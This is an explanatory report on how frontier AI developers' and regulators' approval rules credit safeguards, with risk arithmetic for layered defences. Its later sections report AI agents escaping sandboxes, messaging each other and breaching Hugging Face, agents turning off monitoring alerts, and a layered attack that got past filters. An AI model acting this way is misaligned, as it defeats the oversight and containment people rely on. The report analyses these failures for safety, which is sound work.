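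OpenAI is rewriting its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, later than it had expected. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it in August 2026 because a model called Astra was near that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dated largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI denied that it was tightening its rules solely because of the Hugging Face break-in.

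On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under its existing framework, and no rewritten version of the framework had appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the designation, has its own section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI seems to have set its Critical standard, for now, in an announcement about one model, so finding the current rule means reading both that announcement and the 2025 policy.

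Constantin also put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a large ongoing expense for a safeguard, and crediting the monitoring in an approval means assuming that OpenAI will keep paying for it. The English government raised the same worry about who would maintain flood walls.

OpenAI's more recent proposals may indicate what a new framework would contain. In an essay of 30 November, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI suggested basing shared capability thresholds partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. OpenAI also proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. These limits could loosen as confidence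 in safety techniques grew. They would be stricter than OpenAI's present rules, because safeguards on one model would not be enough on their own to let a developer exceed them. However, OpenAI made the proposal for the whole industry and has not adopted it as an approval rule.

### Anthropic's move from a fixed standard to published reasoning

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to tie each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, a model that crossed certain thresholds had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for deployment, security, or both. The deployment standard required protection that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met it.

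If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. The replacement was a lower-risk alternative in the sense used here, but only as a last resort when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic did not have to compare a model that had adequate safeguards with such an alternative.

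The safeguards could partly substitute for one another. Anthropic's (2026) published history of the policy includes plans from 2024 for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to newly discovered ways around the other layers. For some partners, such as safety testers, Anthropic planned to relax the usual protections and rely on vetting to compensate. A decision-maker who credits the vetting has to be careful not to give the relaxed filters full credit as well.

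A fixed standard lets people check whether the company kept to it. Without a specific policy, Anthropic could not have identified the lapses it found in its own review of the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the danger from these lapses minimal.

But Anthropic could also change the standard. In version 2.2, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The threshold was still linked to the same set of safeguards, but one of them now had to protect against fewer threats.

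Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Instead of applying the fixed link, the company explains its reasoning about the benefits and drawbacks of going ahead, which is closer to a balancing test. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not release a model over the threshold if its filter missed the standard, however useful the model was to hospitals. It can now argue that the usefulness justifies the remaining risk.

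Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the rewrite also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. About five weeks later, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. This is much weaker than a duty to pause, because outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

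In other respects, the new system lets outsiders see more. A report on all deployed models can reveal risks that add up across products, which a decision about one model at a time could miss. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Readers may therefore learn more about the estimated risk than under version 2.2 but have less basis for saying that Anthropic must refuse a particular release.

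Developers still use capability thresholds. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.1 and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 (May 2026). But thresholds are getting harder to apply. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When OpenAI has the same kind of doubt, it treats the threshold as crossed.

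### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's rule is similar to OpenAI's 2025 version but gives the safety case a more formal role. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company tests models for early signs that they are approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches a level associated with misuse, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case for them. The model can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The third version extends such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

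This is also a threshold test on residual risk. The governance body has to decide whether the argument about the safeguards is good enough, but does not have to consider whether an older model would be sufficient.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta instead began with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the scenarios that could cause them. Meta would stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk, meaning that it would uniquely enable one of those scenarios and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. A "high" risk model gave significant help towards a scenario without enabling it, and Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate". OpenAI credits the framework with helping to shape its own choice of which capabilities to track.

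Safeguards thus helped determine a model's grade, much as they had in OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model that would otherwise have been graded critical was not if its safeguards were good enough. Meta also stated that it would consider benefits alongside risks when deciding how to develop and release its models. A single grade that already includes the safeguards is simple to act on, but readers can learn little from it about what would happen if the safeguards failed. With OpenAI's two grades in 2023, one before safeguards and one after, readers could at least see how much the safeguards changed the result.

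### Whether any developer must look for a safer option

No policy described here requires a developer to exhaust lower-risk alternatives before it counts its safeguards. OpenAI considers other deployment conditions only after its safeguards prove inadequate, and Anthropic under version 2.2 would have fallen back on a less capable model only after the same finding. In the earlier example, if 5 assisted attackers a year is acceptable, the larger model with its filter passes under all of these rules without the developer having to mention the smaller model.

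OpenAI's notes on its 2025 changes state that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. A developer who believes this may see no reason to look for a less capable model, since using one would give up benefits without improving safety. The belief depends on the safeguards continuing to work, an assumption that English planners refuse to make about flood walls.

| Policy | What triggers review | When safeguards count | Are benefits weighed? | Must the developer examine alternatives? | Who decides |
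|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers | When deciding whether a review is needed, and again when judging residual risk | Not in the stated test | No; other conditions may come up if safeguards fall short | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Deployment of a model that the relevant laws cover | When judging residual risk, with safety margins | Not in the stated test | No | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
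| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold | When checking them against the required standard | Not in the stated test | No; a less capable model was the fallback if safeguards failed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Regular Risk Reports, with updates for individual models | When estimating risk across all deployed models | Yes | No | Anthropic; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
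| Google DeepMind, third version (2025) | Signs that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level | In the safety case | No explicit step | No | A corporate governance body |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | A model that might enable a catastrophic scenario | When assigning the risk grade | Yes | No | A leadership team |

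## Do AI laws and codes require safer options to be tried first?

None of the laws and codes described below requires a frontier AI developer to rule out a less dangerous model before releasing a more dangerous one. A similar-looking rule in the EU's AI Act ranks types of safeguard within one product, but it does not cover frontier models as such. The rules that do cover frontier models mostly let developers set their own limit on residual risk and take their safeguards into account when checking whether a model is within that limit.

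### Design, then controls, then information

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency patients by urgency. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to an acceptable level. It must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also inform, and sometimes train, the organisations that will use the system.

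Suppose a tool that ranks emergency patients often misses heart attacks in women. The provider could retrain it on better data, have a nurse check every low ranking, or warn hospitals about the weakness. Even if the nurse's check alone would make the residual risk acceptable, the provider would normally still have to retrain the tool if possible, because retraining comes higher in the order.

But the order applies only to ways of making one product safer. Nobody has to consider whether the hospital could use a printed checklist instead. If English flood planning worked this way, a builder would have to raise the ground before relying on pumps, but could build on field C even if the safer field A were still empty.

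The two kinds of rule can overlap, because a provider can also make a system safer by removing a feature. If the tool also recommended drug doses, and those recommendations caused most of the danger, Article 9 might push the provider towards a version without them. However, the provider decides what its system is for. If it describes the product as a tool for ranking patients and choosing doses, it can argue that the product could not do its job without the dosing feature.

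The Act also leaves unclear how much a provider must spend on design. The Commission's original proposal called for reducing risk "as far as possible", which on a strict reading would ignore cost. The final text uses "technically feasible" instead and still sets no express limit on cost, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A legal article, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, links the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company can stop when reducing risk further would cost far more than it is worth. The nurse's check could then matter after all, because retraining would prevent fewer missed heart attacks if the nurse already caught most of them.

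Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Some systems need approval from an independent certifier, which can refuse it. National authorities can also order a dangerous system off the market.

### An order borrowed from machines and medical devices

The order in Article 9 comes from the product-safety hierarchy mentioned earlier. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for safe machinery, the designer of a machine with a blade first tries to arrange the parts so that nobody can reach the blade, then fits a guard, and then warns the operator about any remaining danger. ISO 14971, the equivalent standard for medical devices, puts safe design and manufacture first, then protective measures such as alarms, and then safety information and, where appropriate, training.

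The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has almost the same three steps as Article 9 and lists them in "order of priority". The AI Act omits that phrase, but its second step covers only risks that the provider cannot eliminate, which implies an order.

If a device's residual risk is still too high and the manufacturer has no practicable way to reduce it, ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer consider whether the medical benefits outweigh the risk. Article 9 does not spell out such a fallback. The standard therefore combines ordered safeguards, a threshold test and, for devices that fail that test, a balancing test. It does not require the manufacturer to prove that no other treatment would work.

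These standards are harder to apply to a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues note that specifying the intended use is a key early step in risk management, and that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems. The designer of a metal press can leave out anything that does not help to press metal. But the same knowledge of viruses makes a model useful to a vaccine researcher and dangerous in the hands of somebody planning an attack. Leaving it out by design would affect both users, whereas vetting might block the attacker and still let the researcher use it. However, vetting offers no protection once a thief has the weights, while leaving the knowledge out still would, because a thief cannot easily restore what the model never had.

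### How the EU code accepts risk

General-purpose models have their own chapter in the AI Act. If a company builds a recruitment tool on Claude, Article 9 applies to the tool, while Anthropic has separate duties as the provider of the model. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

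The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary and its safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

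A company that signs the Code must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, it sets measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

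This is a threshold test, and the developer chooses and justifies the limit. The Code encourages safeguards that preserve a model's useful abilities, but it does not list benefits among the factors that make a risk acceptable.

Safeguards count in this decision, but the developer must also show what the model could do without them. It must send the EU's AI Office a report comparing the risk under those safeguards to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The testers must be at least as good at this as the likely attackers. The Code's definition of "model" also generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer cannot ignore an unfiltered copy that its own researchers are running.

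The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, errors in testing, and the possibility that somebody will get around the safeguards or switch them off. The Code therefore requires a margin on the safeguards themselves, whereas OpenAI's 2026 framework leaves this open. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", so two developers with the same filter could reach opposite decisions and both claim to comply.

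The Code lists cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, teaching a model to refuse and restricting access as examples, but unlike Article 9, it does not put safeguards in order. So a developer with a good output filter does not first have to remove as much dangerous material as it can from the training data.

The Code names staged access as a mitigation. A developer might start with vetted users, widen access based on what monitoring shows, or hold back the weights at first. A limited release is one of several ways to make the risk acceptable, and the developer need not try it before a general release. If a filter already keeps the risk of a general release under the limit, the developer can release the model generally without explaining why limiting access to vetted users would not have been enough.

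If the risk is unacceptable, or looks likely to become so soon, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer has a duty to restrict a release only after it has counted its existing safeguards and found them inadequate.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

The Code has a rule for comparing one model with another, meant to reduce paperwork for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must create no materially different route to harm and must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from small differences that do not materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference in design or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous.

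*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude models in three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra work to do on them. For example, it does not need outside evaluators to test them before release.

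The developer therefore has some incentive, but no duty, to release the less capable model. It compares Haiku with Opus to find out how much review Haiku needs, but it doesn't have to ask whether Haiku would meet the needs of customers waiting for Opus. Under a sequential test, the developer would use much of the same evidence to answer that question.

The rule also gives existing safeguards some credit in advance, because the new model's safeguards help it qualify for the lighter review. The reference model may never have had a full review under the Code. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If such grounds emerge later, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the review it skipped.

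Under a separate exemption, a developer does not have to follow the Code's security rules for a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, including one from another company. This is an argument from marginal risk, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### Who can stop a release in the EU

The Code does not require the European Commission to approve a model before its release. The developer must finalise its general safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but can deliver the report on the model on the day of release. It can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see the full evidence for its safeguards.

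After a model is released, the Commission can request under Article 93 of the AI Act that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is a reasonable remedy for a model on the developer's own servers, but a much weaker one for published weights.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Code's basic rule resembles an earlier promise that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to develop and deploy models only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve this, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

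The companies could count their safeguards from the start and did not promise to look for a less dangerous model first. They were to consider advice from governments and others when setting thresholds, but no outsider gained the power to refuse a release. The EU code keeps the same kind of test and adds the safety margin, outside evaluation and a report to a public authority.

The UK Government, which co-hosted the summit, called the commitments voluntary and said it would build on them with binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful systems. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill to do this.

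### State laws in America

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and how they apply and review their safeguards. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model.

The act does not limit residual risk or set an order for considering options. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the act's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government the means to check their claims. They see the act as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which they argue California should pursue.

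California does, however, require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer chose to include a sequential test in its framework, such as first checking whether a smaller model would do, skipping that test could be unlawful. The developer could also remove the commitment, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

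New York came closer to passing a law that could block releases. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report most safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has followed with Senate Bill 315, which also has a framework similar to California's.

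The word "unreasonable" in New York's original ban might have indirectly led courts to consider safer alternatives. In many American states, a person who sues over a badly designed product has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. A judge familiar with that rule might have asked whether the developer could have met the same need more safely. The product rule may still matter for AI, though how far it applies to models is unsettled. Unlike in a sequential test, the court considers the alternative only after somebody has been hurt, and the injured person has to prove it existed.

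### Federal assessment before release

The US government also assesses some models before release, but has published little about how. A Semafor column from August 2026 reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for assessing cybersecurity risks, and did not plan to release the details. Developers were being asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only American developers' top products and leave out cheaper ones.

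The three questions asked about the other rules therefore have no public answer here. A government tester could examine a model with its filter on, with the filter off, or both ways, and the results would support different decisions. It is also unclear what would happen if officials objected on day 29. The columnist thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding a mature test, because the science needed to certify a model as safe does not yet exist. That may be right, but the government could still tell a developer whether its safeguards will count.

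Many other countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risk, restricting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

| Instrument | When do safeguards count? | Must the developer examine alternatives? | Can anyone refuse approval? |
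|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | When judging residual risk, but design changes come first | Only other designs for the same system | An independent certifier, for some systems |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | When judging residual risk, with a safety margin, and when qualifying for lighter review | No | Nobody outside the company before release; the Commission can act afterwards |
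| Seoul commitments (2024) | When comparing residual risk with the company's thresholds | No | Nobody outside the company |
| California, Senate Bill 53 (New York and Illinois have similar acts) | As the developer's published framework provides | Only if that framework requires it | No; the state can seek penalties |
| US federal assessment (2026) | Not public | Not public | Not public |

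## How much should a safeguard lower the estimated risk?

Every approval rule described so far counts safeguards at some point, so whoever applies the rule needs a value for *e*, the share of the risk that a safeguard removes. English planners avoid the problem by refusing to use failure probabilities for flood walls. Chemical companies have used such probabilities for decades, but only for safeguards that meet strict conditions.

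### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to check whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident, such as petrol overflowing from a storage tank. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published the standard guide to the method in 2001. Engineers first estimate how often something will go wrong that could lead to the accident, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed.

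Suppose the system that controls the petrol level fails once every ten years. An alarm then warns an operator, who fails to stop the flow one time in ten. If the operator fails, a separate automatic valve should shut, but it fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. The method ends with a threshold test, in which the company compares this frequency with the one it is willing to tolerate.

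Engineers multiply in a safeguard's failure probability only if the safeguard is independent, dependable and auditable. An independent safeguard still works after the first fault and the failure of the other safeguards. If the alarm reads the same gauge as the control system, one stuck gauge disables both, so the engineers give the alarm no credit and the estimate rises to one overflow in 1,000 years. A dependable safeguard can stop the accident by itself and in time, and records or tests support its estimated failure probability. An auditable safeguard can be checked to confirm that it still works.

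The accident at the Buncefield depot, north of London, in December 2005 shows why the last condition matters. Petrol overflowed from a tank and the vapour exploded. The design documents showed two layers of protection, but neither worked. The gauge had stuck, and investigators found that the separate switch meant to stop the flow had failed because it lacked a padlock that should have held its test lever in position.

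Engineers deliberately use coarse estimates of how much a safeguard reduces risk, usually rounding them to powers of ten. The international standard IEC 61511 limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk.

### Two hundred attempts a year

The same arithmetic works for an AI model. Suppose people try to misuse it 200 times a year, and every attempt would succeed if the model had no protection. Vetting fails to stop an attempt with probability 0.1, a classifier with 0.05, and monitoring with 0.2. If the three fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. The developer should expect 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years.

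If there is also a 0.005 chance that a shared weakness defeats all three layers at once, the probability of success becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.006, and the expected number of successes rises to about 1.2 a year. The shared weakness accounts for 1.0 of that. A classifier ten times better would reduce the total only to about 1.0, whereas halving the chance of a shared failure would reduce it to 0.7. A developer with three decent layers may therefore gain more by looking for weaknesses they share than by improving any one of them.

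Safeguards can share a weakness. A classifier and a monitor built on the same model may misclassify the same request, and one configuration error may switch both off. Safeguards can also depend on each other by design. For example, if a system monitors vetted users less closely, an attacker who gets through vetting also faces weaker monitoring.

The long-run average of 1.2 successes a year is consistent with two different situations. If each attempt has its own 0.005 chance of hitting the weakness, the successes are spread fairly evenly over the years. But if there is a 0.005 chance each year that the weakness becomes common knowledge, the developer should expect about 0.2 successes in a year when it doesn't and 200 in a year when it does. A rule that limits only the average would not distinguish between these situations, though a decision-maker who cares mainly about catastrophes should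 treat them very differently.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose skilled groups make 20 of the 200 attempts, and against them vetting fails with probability 0.5, the classifier 0.3 and monitoring 0.8. The average failure rates over all 200 attempts can still be 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 if the layers do better against everyone else. But the skilled groups alone would succeed 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times a year, twelve times the original estimate.

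| Assumption | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 | 200 |
| Classifier only | 0.05 | 10 |
| Three layers that fail independently | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | about 0.006 | about 1.2 |
| Three layers with the same average failure rates, but 20 skilled attempts | about 0.012 | about 2.4 |

Britain's nuclear regulator deals with this by capping the credit for backup systems. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles*, an operator should generally not claim that a common cause will defeat its backups less than once in 100,000 demands, however many it has. For a complex or novel system, the limit may have to be once in 10,000 or 1,000. AI safeguards are complex and novel, so by this standard the 0.001 in the example is about the most credit a developer could claim for all three layers together.

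### Turning tests into probabilities

Testing all the layers together avoids assuming that they fail independently, but it takes many more attempts. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Showing that the three layers separately meet their figures of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 takes only about 100 attempts in all, but multiplying those figures to get 0.001 relies on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

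The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun working on structured ways to turn safeguard test results into estimates of residual risk. These methods account for each control, the controls in combination, and the security of the surrounding infrastructure.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, set out a procedure in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, and plans how to reassess them after release. It then has to explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough. Stating the requirement first is useful because a developer who had already seen the results could set the requirement to match them.

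It's also unclear what should count as one "demand" on an AI safeguard. When a valve stops a storage tank from overflowing, its success doesn't lead to another demand, but an attacker who is blocked can try again. If each try has a 0.001 chance of success and the tries are independent, someone who makes 700 of them has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer therefore can't learn much about the risk from a failure rate per message without also knowing how many messages an attacker can send before losing access.

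In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring effort. Their hypothetical developer hires red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and estimates how much work they need to get harmful help from an AI assistant. It then uses that estimate in a model of how much such barriers would discourage misuse. For instance, if bypassing the safeguards took ten hours and 40 of 200 attackers would persist that long, the developer would expect 40 successes. If it took 100 hours and only four would persist, the developer would expect four.

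The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so the estimated risk rises if bypassing the safeguards comes to require less effort. The estimate is weakest on how many attackers would persist, because a developer can time its red-teamers but has much less evidence about how patient a terrorist would be. It also has to assume that the red-teamers are as skilled as the attackers they stand in for.

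### Evidence that AI safeguards fail together

Research since 2025 gives several reasons to doubt that AI safeguards fail independently. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open-source set of filters around a model and tested it with requests for help with catastrophic misuse. None of the standard attacks they tried succeeded, so a developer who had run only those attacks would have recorded a failure rate of zero. But an attack designed for the layered structure succeeded 71% of the time, and a version prepared without access to the target system succeeded 33% of the time. The filters were not those of a commercial product.

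Using a different company's model as the monitor may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The questions did not test for misuse or sabotage, so the result doesn't give a value for the shared failure rate, but it does make it hard to assume that the rate is zero.

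Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods for making a model behave as intended with seven ways the methods could fail, to see how much the failures overlap. They point out that methods that all fail under the same conditions would give no more protection together than one would alone. A developer could chart vetting, classifiers and monitoring against possible failures in the same way before estimating how much each one lowers the risk. Any failure that all the safeguards share should go into the calculation separately.

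### What the Hugging Face incident showed about sandboxes

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, several safeguards that looked separate turned out to be connected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran each AI agent in its own sandbox and in most cases meant the agents to work in isolation. But the sandboxes relied on a shared internal service, whose weaknesses affected all of them. Agents also found ways to pass messages to each other, so one agent's discovery could help many others, much like the year in which all 200 misuse attempts succeed.

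The agents' alignment was another layer, and it had weakened too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. This habit made them both less well behaved and more likely to find a fault in the sandbox. Multiplying the failure probability of alignment by that of containment would have ignored this shared cause.

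The test also put unusual strain on the sandbox. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that worked hard on apparently impossible tasks turned to riskier methods. The sandbox had held during ordinary coding exercises, but those had not strained it in this way.

Monitoring would have been the natural backup, but OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour in these evaluations, according to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but a safeguard should not lower the estimated risk in a setting where it is not running.

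An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July.

OpenAI's repairs addressed the connections between layers as well as the layers themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes removing potentially vulnerable shared services and using network controls designed so that breaking one part does not by itself give access to the internet. An engineer doing layer of protection analysis would have asked for similar changes before crediting the controls separately.

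### The replay test

On 29 October OpenAI described an expanded monitoring system, which it had tested by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they could reach outside services.

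The result is encouraging, but it doesn't justify a specific failure probability. OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The company also knew what kinds of behaviour to look for, and in August it described using hindsight from its investigation to make a monitor better at spotting them. Live agents might also change what they do in response to being watched, which recorded agents cannot do.

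A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment failed but monitoring worked, as developers hope when they use several layers. Still, a monitor that misses half of all escapes would have a one-in-four chance of catching two out of two.

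The value of an alert also depends on how quickly the harm would follow. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The pause could therefore come an hour after the flag, which is soon enough if the breach is 30 hours away. If a faster model could do the same damage in 40 minutes, the monitor should get little credit for preventing it, though it could still help limit what followed.

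NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers of monitoring, starting with quick checks of a model's internal activity and moving on to an AI reviewer and then to AI investigators. Counting each layer as a separate safeguard would give the system too much credit, because the layers are mostly steps in one process. The later checks usually receive only what the earlier ones pass on, so they reduce false alarms but cannot catch what the first check missed.

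Suppose the first check catches 95% of real problems, and the next two each pass on 90% of those they receive. About 77% of the problems would then lead to an alert, so the monitoring would miss about 23%. Multiplying the checks' failure rates, as if they were independent barriers, would instead give 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%.

OpenAI has reduced this problem in two ways. It sends traffic from its most sensitive training runs and its internal coding agents straight to the reviewer, skipping the first check. For other traffic, it sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the first check did not flag, so it can estimate how many problems that check misses. If the reviewer found two real problems among 5,000 sampled items, OpenAI could estimate that the first check had missed about 40 among all 100,000 unflagged items. The estimate would not include problems that the reviewer also failed to recognise.

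Independence can also fail more directly, when AI agents tamper with the safeguard. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system meant to monitor its models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

### Do these estimates justify the confidence placed in them?

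In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer broadly attack developers' confidence in their safeguards. They examined five developers' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or set out a process for producing probabilities before and after safeguards. They want developers to publish numbers, even guesses, so that others can criticise the estimates, and point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure.

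Developers have since replaced most of those versions. Anthropic's Risk Reports now partly meet the demand for numbers, while OpenAI's 2026 framework still gives no figure for acceptable risk. A developer that credits its filter without giving a number is still guessing how much the filter lowers the risk, and nobody else can check the guess. If the developer writes down "0.005 for shared failures", a colleague can at least ask where the 0.005 came from.

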